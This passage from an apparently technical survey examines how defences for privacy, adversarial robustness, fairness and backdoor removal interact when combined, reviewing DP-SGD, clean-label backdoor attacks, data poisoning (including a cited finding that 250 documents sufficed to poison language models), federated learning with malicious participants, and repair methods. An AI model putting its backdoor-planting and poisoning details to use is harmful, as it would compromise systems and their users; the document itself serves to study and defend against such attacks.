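DP-SGD limits membership leakage, so an obvious remedy is to use it for adversarial training. Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, explain why the two work badly together. They study a linear classifier that trains on the worst ℓ2 change of size ρ. At the best weights θ, the curvature of the loss in any direction that would turn the weight vector is

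ρ / (2‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. High curvature means that a small error in the weights raises the loss a lot. A larger ρ increases the curvature directly. Clipping increases it indirectly, because shorter gradients keep the weights small. With ρ = 0.1, for instance, shrinking the weight vector from length 2 to length 0.5 raises the curvature from 0.025 to 0.1. The noise in DP-SGD then keeps pushing the weights away from their best values. It also tends to lengthen the weight vector, which partly offsets the effect of clipping.

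The team trained thousands of linear classifiers on MNIST and found, as predicted, that larger perturbations and tighter clipping led to higher curvature, which was associated with lower test accuracy. They also trained small neural networks on MNIST. Without privacy, adversarial training changed clean accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2%. With privacy at ε = 3.8, it lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 94.4%. It also improved robust accuracy less in private networks than in non-private ones, and this difference was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

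Part of the accuracy lost when combining robustness with privacy comes from limited training data. Hayes and colleagues cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning a linear classifier that is both robust and private takes more examples than learning one with either property alone.

### Making joint training work

Adversarial training also creates altered copies of each record, and every copy can reveal something about the original. If a developer makes three copies of an X-ray and clips the four gradients separately, that patient can move the gradient sum by 4C instead of C, and the noise has to be four times as large to hide it. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, avoid this by averaging a record's gradients before clipping:

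clip( (1/(K + 1)) Σ ∇L(θ; xⱼ, y), C )

The sum includes the original image and its K altered copies, but one record still changes the total by at most C, so the copies use no extra privacy budget. Randomized smoothing can then certify the finished network without using more of the budget, because it doesn't use the training data again.

The network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3 and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Clean accuracy in the table is for the network without smoothing.

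| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% |

Adding robustness to the private network lowered clean accuracy by only about two points. Training on copies of the images with random noise worked almost as well as training on adversarial copies, which take much more computation to produce. On MNIST, where the networks started from random weights, noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 88.3% to 95.7% and left clean accuracy at 98.1%. Wu and colleagues did not train a non-private network on noisy copies, so the table does not show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network was pretrained on ImageNet, whose images the privacy guarantee does not cover.

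In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that earlier private networks looked fragile because researchers had tuned them only for clean accuracy. The clipping limit and the step size don't affect ε, so a developer can choose them for robustness without weakening privacy. For CIFAR-10, Bu and Zhang privately trained only a final linear layer on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The private networks in the table have ε = 2, and the attacks are ℓ∞.

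| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ρ = 4/255 | Robust accuracy, ρ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for clean accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private and adversarial | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial, not private | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

Tuning made a very large difference, and a private network could be more robust than an ordinary one. But when both networks used adversarial training, privacy still lowered clean accuracy by three points and robust accuracy by 7.5 to 13.4 points.

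The benefit of tuning may also depend on training just one layer. When Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a network on celebrity photographs, without searching carefully for robust settings, robust accuracy was close to 1% at ρ = 2/255 with or without privacy. A second architecture reached 10% at one privacy level. These results are evidence that privacy need not make a network less robust, but not that it makes a network robust.

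### Robustness certificates from differential privacy

The mathematics of differential privacy can also certify robustness if it is applied to pixels instead of training records. Lecuyer and colleagues did this in 2019 with a method called PixelDP. They add enough noise that changing the image by up to ρ can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Suppose the network gives its favourite answer with probability p and the runner-up with probability q. After the worst allowed change, the favourite still has a probability of at least (p − δ)/e^ε, and the runner-up has at most e^ε·q + δ. The favourite therefore stays ahead if

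p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and q = 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.43, so an answer with p = 0.8 is certified. Later work on randomized smoothing certifies a larger radius with the same noise. For σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 90%, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.32, compared with about 0.1 from a standard DP bound for Gaussian noise.

This ε does not measure the privacy of the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a network in the ordinary way and adds noise to each new X-ray before classifying it. The weights still contain whatever the network memorized, and anyone who has them can leave out the noise and run a membership inference attack. Even if the hospital publishes only the noisy answers, the guarantee limits how much those answers depend on the new X-ray's pixels, but not how much they depend on whose records were in the training set. DP-SGD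 limits the effect of each training record on the network, but not the effect of each input pixel on the network's answer, which is why a private network can have a certified accuracy of only 3.3%.

### When hiding faces makes a network fragile

Robustness can also conflict with a different kind of privacy. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct what a class looks like. In face recognition each class is one person, so a good reconstruction shows that person's face. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer tested how defences against this attack affect robustness. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions in which a separate network recognised the right person.

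The table shows four networks with the same architecture, trained on one face dataset. TL-DMI fine-tunes only part of a pretrained network on the private faces, and MID limits how much information about the input reaches the network's inner layers. NegLS instead makes it harder for the attack to follow the network's gradients.

| Defence | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ρ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
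| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 16.0% | 90.6% | 76.9% |

Robust accuracy at three small radii predicted leakage almost perfectly across 18 networks, which were either undefended or had defences that aim to limit information about the training images. Torp and colleagues explain this by faint features that help a network classify images but that people can't see. A network that relies on these features can recognise a person, but an image reconstructed from them does not look like that person. To test this, they rewarded networks for learning such features. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the networks became easier to attack.

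The trade-off is narrow in scope. At the usual attack radius, ρ = 8/255, every network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of about 0%, so the researchers compared them at much smaller radii, such as 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one brightness level. The results show how fragile networks differ from one another, but are weak evidence about networks that withstand the usual attacks. The pattern also did not hold for defences that interfere with the attack's gradients, such as NegLS, which leaked less than TL-DMI and kept most of its robust accuracy.

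A network that resists inversion can still be vulnerable to membership inference. In one experiment, a network trained on randomly labelled face images memorized nearly all of them. The inversion attack failed completely because the network had learned nothing general about any face. But anyone who knew an image and its random label could have told with near certainty whether the pair was in the training set.

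### How adversarial training can help a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that making a network robust can make it more vulnerable to backdoors, even though a robust network ignores small changes to its input. They added a small sticker to one corner of 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left every label correct. They then trained one network in the ordinary way and another adversarially.

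| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The researchers explain this by the difference between faint and strong features. In a clean-label attack, an ordinary network relies little on the sticker because the image already contains plenty of evidence for the correct label. Adversarial training makes the faint part of that evidence useless. The sticker remains reliable because changing each pixel by a few brightness levels cannot erase it, so the network learns to rely on it more. Training for certified robustness had the same effect, raising attack success on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

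Adversarial training also changed which backdoor defences worked. Weng and colleagues tested two data filters on CIFAR-10. When the poisoned images were relabelled and the network was trained normally, the filters found 82% and 100% of them. When the poisoned images had correct labels and the network was trained adversarially, the filters found about 50%, which is no better than picking images from the target class at random, since half of that class was poisoned. A method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network did better after adversarial training, reducing a complex trigger's success rate to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% after ordinary training. Because the labels and the training method both differed in these comparisons, the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

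The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) questioned whether the paper's findings were best phrased as a trade-off. The reviewer took the evidence to show that robust networks rely on different features and so learn triggers more readily when these appear with the correct class. This narrower claim fits later results better.

### Which triggers adversarial training removes

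Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on whether its changes to the images can damage the trigger. Besides changing pixel brightness, they trained networks on images in which an attack had shifted pixels slightly. The table compares these methods with random changes on CIFAR-10.

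| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small sticker | Adversarial, shifted pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Small sticker | Randomly shifted pixels | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Adversarial, brightness, ρ = 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Random brightness noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

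Small brightness changes can disrupt a faint picture used as a backdoor trigger but leave a bold sticker intact. Shifting pixels distorts the sticker but did not work well against the faint picture. At similar clean accuracy, random changes were much less effective than changes found by an attack.

The size of the change also matters. Training on brightness changes of ρ = 12/255 left the sticker attack's success rate at 100%. Training at 16/255 made the attack fail almost always, but clean accuracy dropped to about 70%. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Weng and colleagues mostly used smaller changes, which could not remove their sticker.

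A defender rarely knows the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined brightness changes with shifted pixels. On average across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination cut attack success from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. NAD, which fine-tunes a network using a second network as teacher, kept 88.2% clean accuracy and left attack success at 7.8%, but it needs some clean data. The combined method's loss of almost 13 points of accuracy is large for a backdoor defence, though the method may also provide some robustness.

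### How far a privacy guarantee limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a network, so it should also limit what an attacker can do by inserting one. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, are cautiously optimistic about this, but note that the usual privacy guarantee covers single records, whereas robustness to poisoning concerns groups of them.

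The guarantee for a group follows from applying the single-record guarantee repeatedly. Let X₀ be the clean dataset and let X₁, X₂ and X₃ contain one, two and three poisoned records. Let S be the set of networks in which the backdoor works on a certain triggered image. If δ is small enough to ignore,

Pr[ M(X₃) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(X₂) ∈ S ] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[ M(X₁) ∈ S ] ≤ e^(3ε) · Pr[ M(X₀) ∈ S ]

For k poisoned records the factor is e^(kε), which is about 20 for ε = 1 and k = 3. The allowance δ also grows, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), or about 11δ in this example. The table shows the highest rate at which poisoning could make a network give the attacker's answer on that image, if a network trained on clean data would give it 1% of the time.

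| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | no useful limit |
| 30 | 20% | no useful limit |

The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who alters existing records instead of inserting new ones. Each alteration counts as a removal and an insertion, so the factor for k altered records is e^(2kε). Real attacks also use far more records than the guarantee can cover. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison the language models in their experiments. At ε = 1, the factor for 250 inserted documents is e^250, or about 3.7 × 10^108.

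The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, so private training might still stop ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with 1% or 5% of the images poisoned (500 or 2,500 images). On average, attack success fell from 97.2% to 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 70.7%. The effect depended heavily on the trigger. A small sticker with a random pattern worked 4.1% of the time, while one with a checkerboard pattern worked 99.9%.

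This was a weak form of privacy. If their noise level of 0.1 is the σ in DP-SGD, it is below the floor that Ertan and van Dijk calculated for any realistic number of training steps. More noise might stop more attacks, but it would also reduce accuracy further.

A more basic difficulty is that DP-SGD treats poisoned and honest records alike. Clipping limits each poisoned gradient, but hundreds of them can still push the weights in the same direction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network, for example, learned to recognise most eights from only 500 images. A network that can learn a small group of honest images can probably also learn a group of poisoned images of the same size that share a trigger. Adding enough noise to prevent this would also keep the network from learning the honest group.

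### Private training with malicious participants

The conflict is stronger when several hospitals train a network together without sharing their records. Each hospital computes a gradient from its own patients' records and sends it to a server, adding noise first if the hospitals don't trust the server. If some hospitals may be malicious, the server also has to ignore suspicious gradients, for example by taking the median instead of the average.

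Noise makes malicious gradients harder to recognise. Suppose 100 hospitals report a number whose true value is 1, and ten of them are malicious. Without noise, a report of 10 stands out. If the honest hospitals add noise with a standard deviation of 5, many of their reports will be nearly as extreme. All the malicious hospitals can then report 10 without standing out, which raises the expected average from 1 to 1.9. With 10,000 hospitals, 1,000 of them malicious, the random noise in the average almost disappears, but the error of 0.9 remains.

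Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy*, describe a theorem with the same pattern. For a class of convex problems, the extra training error has two parts, which are proportional to

d/(ε²nm²) and (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²)

where n is the number of participants, f of whom are malicious, m is the number of records each one holds, and d is the number of parameters. Privacy alone causes the left-hand term, which shrinks as more participants join. The right-hand term comes from combining privacy with protection against malicious participants. It doesn't shrink if the malicious share f/n stays the same, and no algorithm can avoid it. More records per participant reduce both terms.

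Ignoring constants, the right-hand term is f/d times the left-hand one, so it would be relatively small in a model with millions of parameters and a few malicious participants. But SMEA, the only known filter that achieves this minimum, takes exponentially longer to run as the number of malicious participants grows. Faster filters, such as the median, lose more accuracy. The theorem also assumes convexity, so it does not give the loss for a neural network.

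Encryption avoids the noise but takes much more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted gradients without reading them. Allouah and colleagues cite a system that averages nine participants' gradients in 1.1 seconds for a model with 1.25 million parameters. A median or similar filter takes more than two minutes, even for a smaller model with 713,000 parameters. Over 500 training steps, averaging would take about nine minutes and filtering at least 17 hours.

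Some of these drawbacks come from assuming that the server can't be trusted. If participants trust it to add the noise after combining their gradients, the error from privacy alone is n times smaller. Another system splits the work between two servers, which must not collude and which use some clean data to spot malicious gradients. It lost at most 3% accuracy when a fifth of the participants were malicious. But encrypting or splitting the gradients protects patients only during training. The finished network can still reveal who was in the training data, so a hospital that publishes it would need differential privacy to limit this.

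## Enforcing three or four properties at once

Enforcing all four properties involves six pairs of defences that could conflict, and some conflicts may appear only when three or four defences are combined. Researchers mainly combine defences by training for several properties at once, applying separate defences at different stages, or repairing a network after training.

### Several properties in one training objective

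To train for robustness and fairness together, a developer can take the average worst-case loss from adversarial training and add a fairness penalty:

J(θ) = average worst-case loss + α · | average loss in group A − average loss in group B |

The penalty makes it hard to add privacy by minimizing this objective with DP-SGD. DP-SGD limits a record's influence by clipping its gradient, which works for the ordinary loss because each record has its own term. The penalty depends on all the records at once. Suppose the average loss is 0.501 in group A and 0.500 among 1,000 patients in group B, so the penalty pushes the loss down in group A and up in group B. Adding one patient with a loss of 2.5 to group B raises that group's average to 0.502, and the penalty now pushes every record's loss the other way. Clipping the new patient's gradient does not hide this change, because it also appears in everyone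 else's gradients.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe two solutions by Yaghini and colleagues, one of which combines DP-SGD with a penalty for violating demographic parity. Measuring the violation on a public dataset uses none of the privacy budget, but it makes the correction depend on how closely that dataset matches the private population.

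The other solution splits the private records among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, the developer adds noise to the votes, and a "student" model trains only on the public examples. The fairness constraint applies to the votes, so the student learns from labels that are already private and fairer.

Some networks trained for both privacy and fairness lose little accuracy. The small census network in Watson's paper lost about one point. But Duddu and colleagues find that joint objectives usually reduce protection or accuracy somewhat. Most are designed for one pair of defences, and some work only for simple models such as logistic regression. Backdoor defences are especially hard to include because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Some methods instead limit the influence of outliers during adversarial training, but this may also reduce what the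 network learns from rare but legitimate records.

The developer also has to decide how much weight each property gets. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can miss good compromises, as these three invented networks show.

| Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Fairness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

Networks A, B and C are all on the Pareto front. Suppose a developer gives the fairness gap weight w and the lost accuracy weight 1 − w, then picks the network with the lowest weighted sum. The sums are 10w for A, 6 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. Either A or C always scores 5 or less, so the developer never picks B, whatever the weights. A developer who instead allows a gap of at most seven points and then maximizes accuracy gets B.

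Enforcing more properties means more settings to tune. Testing every combination of five values for each of three loss weights takes 125 training runs. If every run uses the same private records, each one uses some of the privacy budget.

### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Networks with almost the same accuracy, known as a Rashomon set, can differ in other properties. A developer can therefore choose the fairest or most private one without giving up accuracy. In Askari and Golnari's audit, for example, two versions of BiomedCLIP differed by only 0.002 in diagnosis AUC on CheXpert but by 0.13 in the AUC of a membership inference attack.

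Choosing the network that tests best out of many can make it look better than it is. Suppose 50 networks all have a true fairness gap of five points, and the test measures each gap with a standard error of two points. The lowest measured gap will typically be about half a point, even though all 50 networks are equally fair. The developer needs new data to measure the chosen network's gap.

The method also can't produce a property that every candidate lacks. Ordinary networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at the standard radii, so the candidates would have to come from robust training. If they all learned from the same poisoned data, they may all have the backdoor. A developer can choose the network that leaks least under known attacks, but differential privacy has to come from the training itself. If the developer trains 20 candidates with differential privacy at ε = 1 each, adding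 up the ε values gives a total of up to 20.

### Defences at different stages

A developer can apply existing defences one after another instead of designing a new objective. For example, they might filter the training data, train with a fairness penalty and prune the finished network. A simple rule for avoiding conflicts is to use at most one defence at each stage, which assumes that defences at different stages don't interfere.

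Duddu and colleagues tested such combinations on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The network predicted whether a person was under 30, and the sensitive attribute was sex. The table compares networks trained with a fairness penalty, pruned to remove a backdoor, or both. The last row adds a method that explains individual predictions.

| Defences | Clean accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Attack success |
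|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 28.1 points | 100.0% |
| Fairness penalty | 76.9% | 10.9 points | not reported |
| Pruning | 65.4% | not reported | 8.6% |
| Fairness penalty, then pruning | 66.7% | 2.7 points | 20.2% |
| Fairness penalty, pruning, explanations | 69.4% | 8.1 points | 0.1% |

Combining pruning with a fairness penalty made the network fairer and usually removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, so the fairness penalty doesn't seem to have made the drop worse.

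The explanation method does not change the network, so the last two rows describe the same defended network, trained and pruned in separate sets of runs. The differences between these rows show how much the results vary. Attack success averaged 20.2% over five runs with a standard deviation of 39.9 points, which would be expected if pruning removed the backdoor in four runs and left it fully working in the fifth.

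Duddu and colleagues also tested other sets of three defences and report that they can work together, but no set covered more than two of robustness, fairness, backdoor removal and privacy. The additional defences were explanations or watermarks, which are hidden marks that help an owner prove who made a network or dataset. Two sets have identical reported results on clothing images, although one removes backdoors by fine-tuning and the other by pruning, so one row was probably copied by mistake.

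### Predicting conflicts with DEF\CON

The simple rule often fails because a later defence can undo an earlier one. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose DEF\CON, a short set of rules for predicting, without training a network, whether two defences conflict.

1. If both defences work at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole network or the whole dataset. Otherwise they are compatible.
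2. If they work at different stages, the developer checks whether the earlier one relies on something that is normally a security risk. Many watermarks do, because they are backdoors that the owner plants deliberately. If the earlier defence relies on no such risk, the two are compatible.
3. If it does rely on one, they conflict when the later defence reduces that risk. Otherwise they are compatible.

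In the experiments, adversarial training conflicted severely with the pruning that followed it. DEF\CON predicts no conflict, because the two defences work at different stages and adversarial training doesn't rely on a backdoor or any other risk.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Undefended | 91.0% | 8.0% |
| Clothing images | Adversarial training | 86.9% | 76.6% |
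| Clothing images | Adversarial training, then pruning | 90.4% | 46.0% |
| Faces | Undefended | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Faces | Adversarial training | 73.4% | 37.4% |
| Faces | Adversarial training, then pruning | 80.3% | 0.0% |

On the face images, pruning seems to have undone adversarial training completely. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have seen a seven-point improvement. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the network uses some of the same weights to store the backdoor and to resist attacks. Trying other settings for both defences did not remove the conflict.

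They measure DEF\CON by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on compatible pairs and on conflicting ones.

| Test | DEF\CON | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs from earlier research | 90% | 40% |
| Thirty new pairs | 86% | 36% |

DEF\CON's 86% on the new pairs includes one pair whose conflict disappeared after the researchers changed the defences' settings. Before that change, it scored 81%. The simple rule is easy to beat, because always predicting "compatible" would score 50%. The rule identified no conflicts in either test.

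The new pairs are the fairer test because Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to refine their rules. But even these results provide little evidence about the four properties in this report. All eight conflicts that DEF\CON correctly predicted across the two tests involved a watermark that a later defence weakened. Only two of the thirty new pairs combined two of the four properties. DEF\CON was right about the fairness penalty followed by pruning and wrong about adversarial training followed by pruning. Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, such as adversarial training with DP-SGD.

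DEF\CON also leaves out clean accuracy, which Duddu and colleagues assess separately by comparing a combination with the least accurate of its individual defences. By that standard, the pruned and fairer face network's accuracy of 66.7% is acceptable, because pruning alone gives 65.4%. DEF\CON checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair, so it can't predict a conflict that appears only when all of them are present.

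### Repairing a trained network

A developer can also start with a finished network and change a few of its weights. CARE, the causality-based method that Sun and colleagues published in 2022, first looks for the units most responsible for a fault. It fixes one unit's output at a chosen value, runs the network on many inputs and measures the average misbehaviour. For a backdoor, misbehaviour means how strongly the network favours the attacker's class. CARE repeats this for every unit it considers, then selects the top 10%.

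It then searches for new weights for those units by minimizing

(1 − w) × violation + w × (1 − accuracy)

where w sets the importance of accuracy. The search starts 20 candidate solutions from the original weights. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best weights it has found itself and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. The table shows some of the results. The violation is the demographic parity gap for the fairness tasks and attack success for the backdoor tasks.

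| Task | Violation before | Violation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, fairness by race | 4.3 points | 1.2 points | 88% | 85% |
| Income, fairness by sex | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | 88% | 86% |
| Bank marketing, fairness by age | 5.4 points | 0.3 points | 92% | 91% |
| Traffic signs, backdoor | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Clothing images, backdoor | 99.8% | 0.1% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

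Repair lowered accuracy only slightly in most of these tasks, but the benefit was sometimes small too. When repair targeted fairness by sex, accuracy fell by two points and the gap narrowed by 0.6 points.

How much accuracy a repair loses depends on which units it changes. When Sun and colleagues ran the search over all the weights in the same amount of time CARE had, accuracy in the fairness tasks fell by about 20 points on average. Choosing units by their gradients instead of by CARE's method lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. Better weights existed for the same networks, so these losses came from a poor search.

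CARE's almost perfect backdoor results come from a test that used a reconstructed trigger instead of the attacker's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction doesn't look exactly like the original. Attack success of 0% therefore shows that the reconstructed trigger no longer works, but the attacker's own trigger might still have some effect.

SHARPEN, a newer method from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead assigns blame using Shapley values, which divide a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every possible order. Suppose unit A alone raises the score of a wrong class by 2, unit B alone raises it by 0, and both together raise it by 6. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. B adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so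 its share is 2.

Computing exact Shapley values for a large network would take too long, so SHARPEN approximates them. To locate a backdoor, it compares each layer's contributions in the faulty network with those in a clean one, picks the layers that differ most, and then finds the most suspicious units within them. An evolutionary search then adjusts those units' weights, tracking which changes work well together so that it can change several connected units at once.

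Tests covered backdoors, small adversarial changes to inputs and unfairness, and the accuracy loss was typically under two points. The method needs a clean network, which limits its use against backdoors, because a developer who already has one for the same task could often just use it. For adversarial changes, the paper defines attack success over a given set of altered inputs. A low success rate on that set doesn't show that the repaired network would withstand a new attack designed for it.

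Neither method provides differential privacy. A network trained without privacy may contain information about any of its training records, and changing a few weights to correct another fault doesn't limit how much of that information remains.

Repairing several faults is also harder than repairing one. CARE was tested on fairness, backdoors and the safety of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but each network was repaired for only one of these. A second repair could change some of the same weights and undo the first. Combining all the violations in one formula would avoid this, but the developer would again have to choose how much each violation counts.

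### Whether memorization explains the interactions

If most conflicts had a common cause, developers could predict them without testing every combination. In a 2023 survey, also titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") but separate from the backdoor survey, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that defences affect unrelated risks through a shared mechanism, by changing how much a network overfits or memorizes.

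They define overfitting as the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorization by Feldman's comparison of training with and without one record. In a small demonstration, they produce each without the other by adding noise to only the training data or only the test data. This is possible because the noise makes the training and test data follow different distributions.

The survey then links defences and risks to factors that influence overfitting and memorization. The table shows some of these links. The decision boundary is where the network's answer changes from one class to another.

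| Factor | Adversarial training | Differential privacy | Group fairness | Effect of a higher value on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the loss | raises it | lowers it | no link listed | less risk from small input changes |
| Difference in outputs between training records and other records | raises it | lowers it | no link listed | more membership inference |
| Distance from training records to the decision boundary | raises it | lowers it | lowers it | less risk from small input changes, less membership inference |

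The table fits several known results, including the extra leakage from adversarial training. Fairness methods can move the decision boundary closer to some records, which makes the network easier to attack and may reveal more about those records. In long-tailed data, rare records make adversarial training and differential privacy less effective and increase the risks from small input changes, poisoning, membership inference and unfairness.

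But the factors can also have opposite effects. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most training records, which should reduce membership inference, but it also makes the difference in outputs larger, which should increase it. Song and colleagues found that leakage increased. A developer therefore needs to know which factor has the larger effect, because counting the factors on each side can give the wrong answer.

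Fitting known results is also weak support for the conjecture, because Duddu, Szyller and Asokan took some of the links from the same studies that found the interactions. They also predicted two interactions that nobody had studied and confirmed them in experiments, which is better evidence. These two successes make the conjecture useful for choosing what to test, but they don't show that it covers every conflict. For instance, when a filter removes a planted watermark, the conflict is easy to explain without measuring how much the network overfits.

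### Testing hundreds of combinations

A more direct approach is to automate the tests. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that packages each defence with the software it needs, generates the valid combinations and runs them. If many combinations start with the same steps, it runs those steps once and reuses the result.

Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 published defences but could use only 14. Of the rest, 11 had no public code, four worked only on tabular data and six had errors the team couldn't fix. The main experiments used 11 of the 14, in more than 700 combinations, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. These 11 cover robustness, poisoning and privacy, as well as watermarks, explanations and fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen network by how it behaves.

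The team called a change in a defence's performance moderate if it exceeded 2% and severe if it exceeded 5%. The results for 13 of 15 pairs matched those of at least one earlier study. They confirmed, for example, that adversarial training conflicts with later pruning, and that differential privacy can conflict with robustness.

The effect of combining defences depended on when each was applied. Removing outliers from the data before adversarial training improved the measures for both defences, but pruning the network afterwards caused a conflict. Defences applied before or during training caused some interference in over 95% of their combinations, while those applied after training tended to cause fewer problems.

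Order also mattered within a stage. When the network was later trained adversarially or pruned, filtering the data and then adding a watermark worked better than the reverse, probably because a filter applied second removes some of the watermarked images. The watermark was added to 10% of the training images, and the filter was set to an outlier rate of 10%.

Duddu and colleagues had predicted that adversarial training would be compatible with both fingerprinting and explanations, but Landseer found that it conflicts with each. Landseer also found a conflict between differential privacy and fingerprinting, where two earlier papers had reported none. Sharma and colleagues note that the studies differed in their datasets, networks, measures or versions of the defences, so neither side necessarily made a mistake. The disagreements suggest that a finding of compatibility or conflict may apply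 only to the particular methods tested.

In combinations of five defences, adding fingerprinting or explanations appeared to improve robustness by more than 5%. Both methods only examine the finished network, so they can't make it more robust. The change probably comes from variation between runs or from how the team compared them, and some of the other reported effects could have the same cause.

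Landseer's privacy results are also weak evidence about strong guarantees. Its private networks had ε = 50, which allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Landseer tested privacy with membership inference attacks, so its results show resistance to those attacks but no useful formal protection. Its main result tables list changes in the defences' own measures but omit clean accuracy, so a combination marked as free of conflict could still be too inaccurate to use.

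The main experiments leave out fairness. The survey included five fairness defences, but four worked only on tabular data. The team ran the fifth on images, though it is not among the 11 defences with listed settings and does not appear in the result tables. CIFAR-10 would also be a poor test of fairness, because its images show animals and vehicles, which don't belong to demographic groups.

Landseer's experiments therefore cover three of the four properties. None of the combinations reported in its tables includes defences for robustness, poisoning and privacy, though some of the 700 combinations probably do. Duddu and colleagues covered all four properties across their experiments, but at most two on any one network. Neither paper measures all four on the same network or gives a guarantee that covers them all.

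### Why guarantees do not simply add up

Even if a developer has a separate proof for each property, the proofs may not apply to the same network. A Lipschitz certificate depends on the exact weights, so it no longer applies if the developer later prunes the network or repairs its fairness. The new weights may amplify changes to the input more than the old ones did. The developer has to certify the final version and repeat the robustness and fairness checks after every further repair.

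Changing the data before training can weaken a privacy guarantee. Duddu and colleagues write that such changes use none of the privacy budget, which is true if the developer alters each record separately, for example by stamping a watermark on it. But a filter that removes outliers usually compares each record with all the others. If it discards records more than two standard deviations from the average, one extreme new record might raise the standard deviation enough to let 20 others back in. The training sets DP-SGD receives with and without the new record would then differ in 20 records instead of one. At ε = 1, the new record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, instead of 2.7.

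A differential privacy guarantee still holds after later changes to the network that use no private data. But repairs usually need data to measure the fault and check accuracy. If a hospital repairs a differentially private network with its patients' records and adds no noise, the guarantee no longer covers those patients.

A network can also meet two guarantees without giving the combined protection a developer wants. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of unmodified X-rays in both group A and group B, and its overall certified accuracy is 80%. If group B makes up a fifth of the patients, certified accuracy could be 88% in group A and 48% in group B. The fairness and robustness guarantees would both hold, but group B would have much less protection from attacks. To rule this out, the developer has to certify robustness separately for each group.

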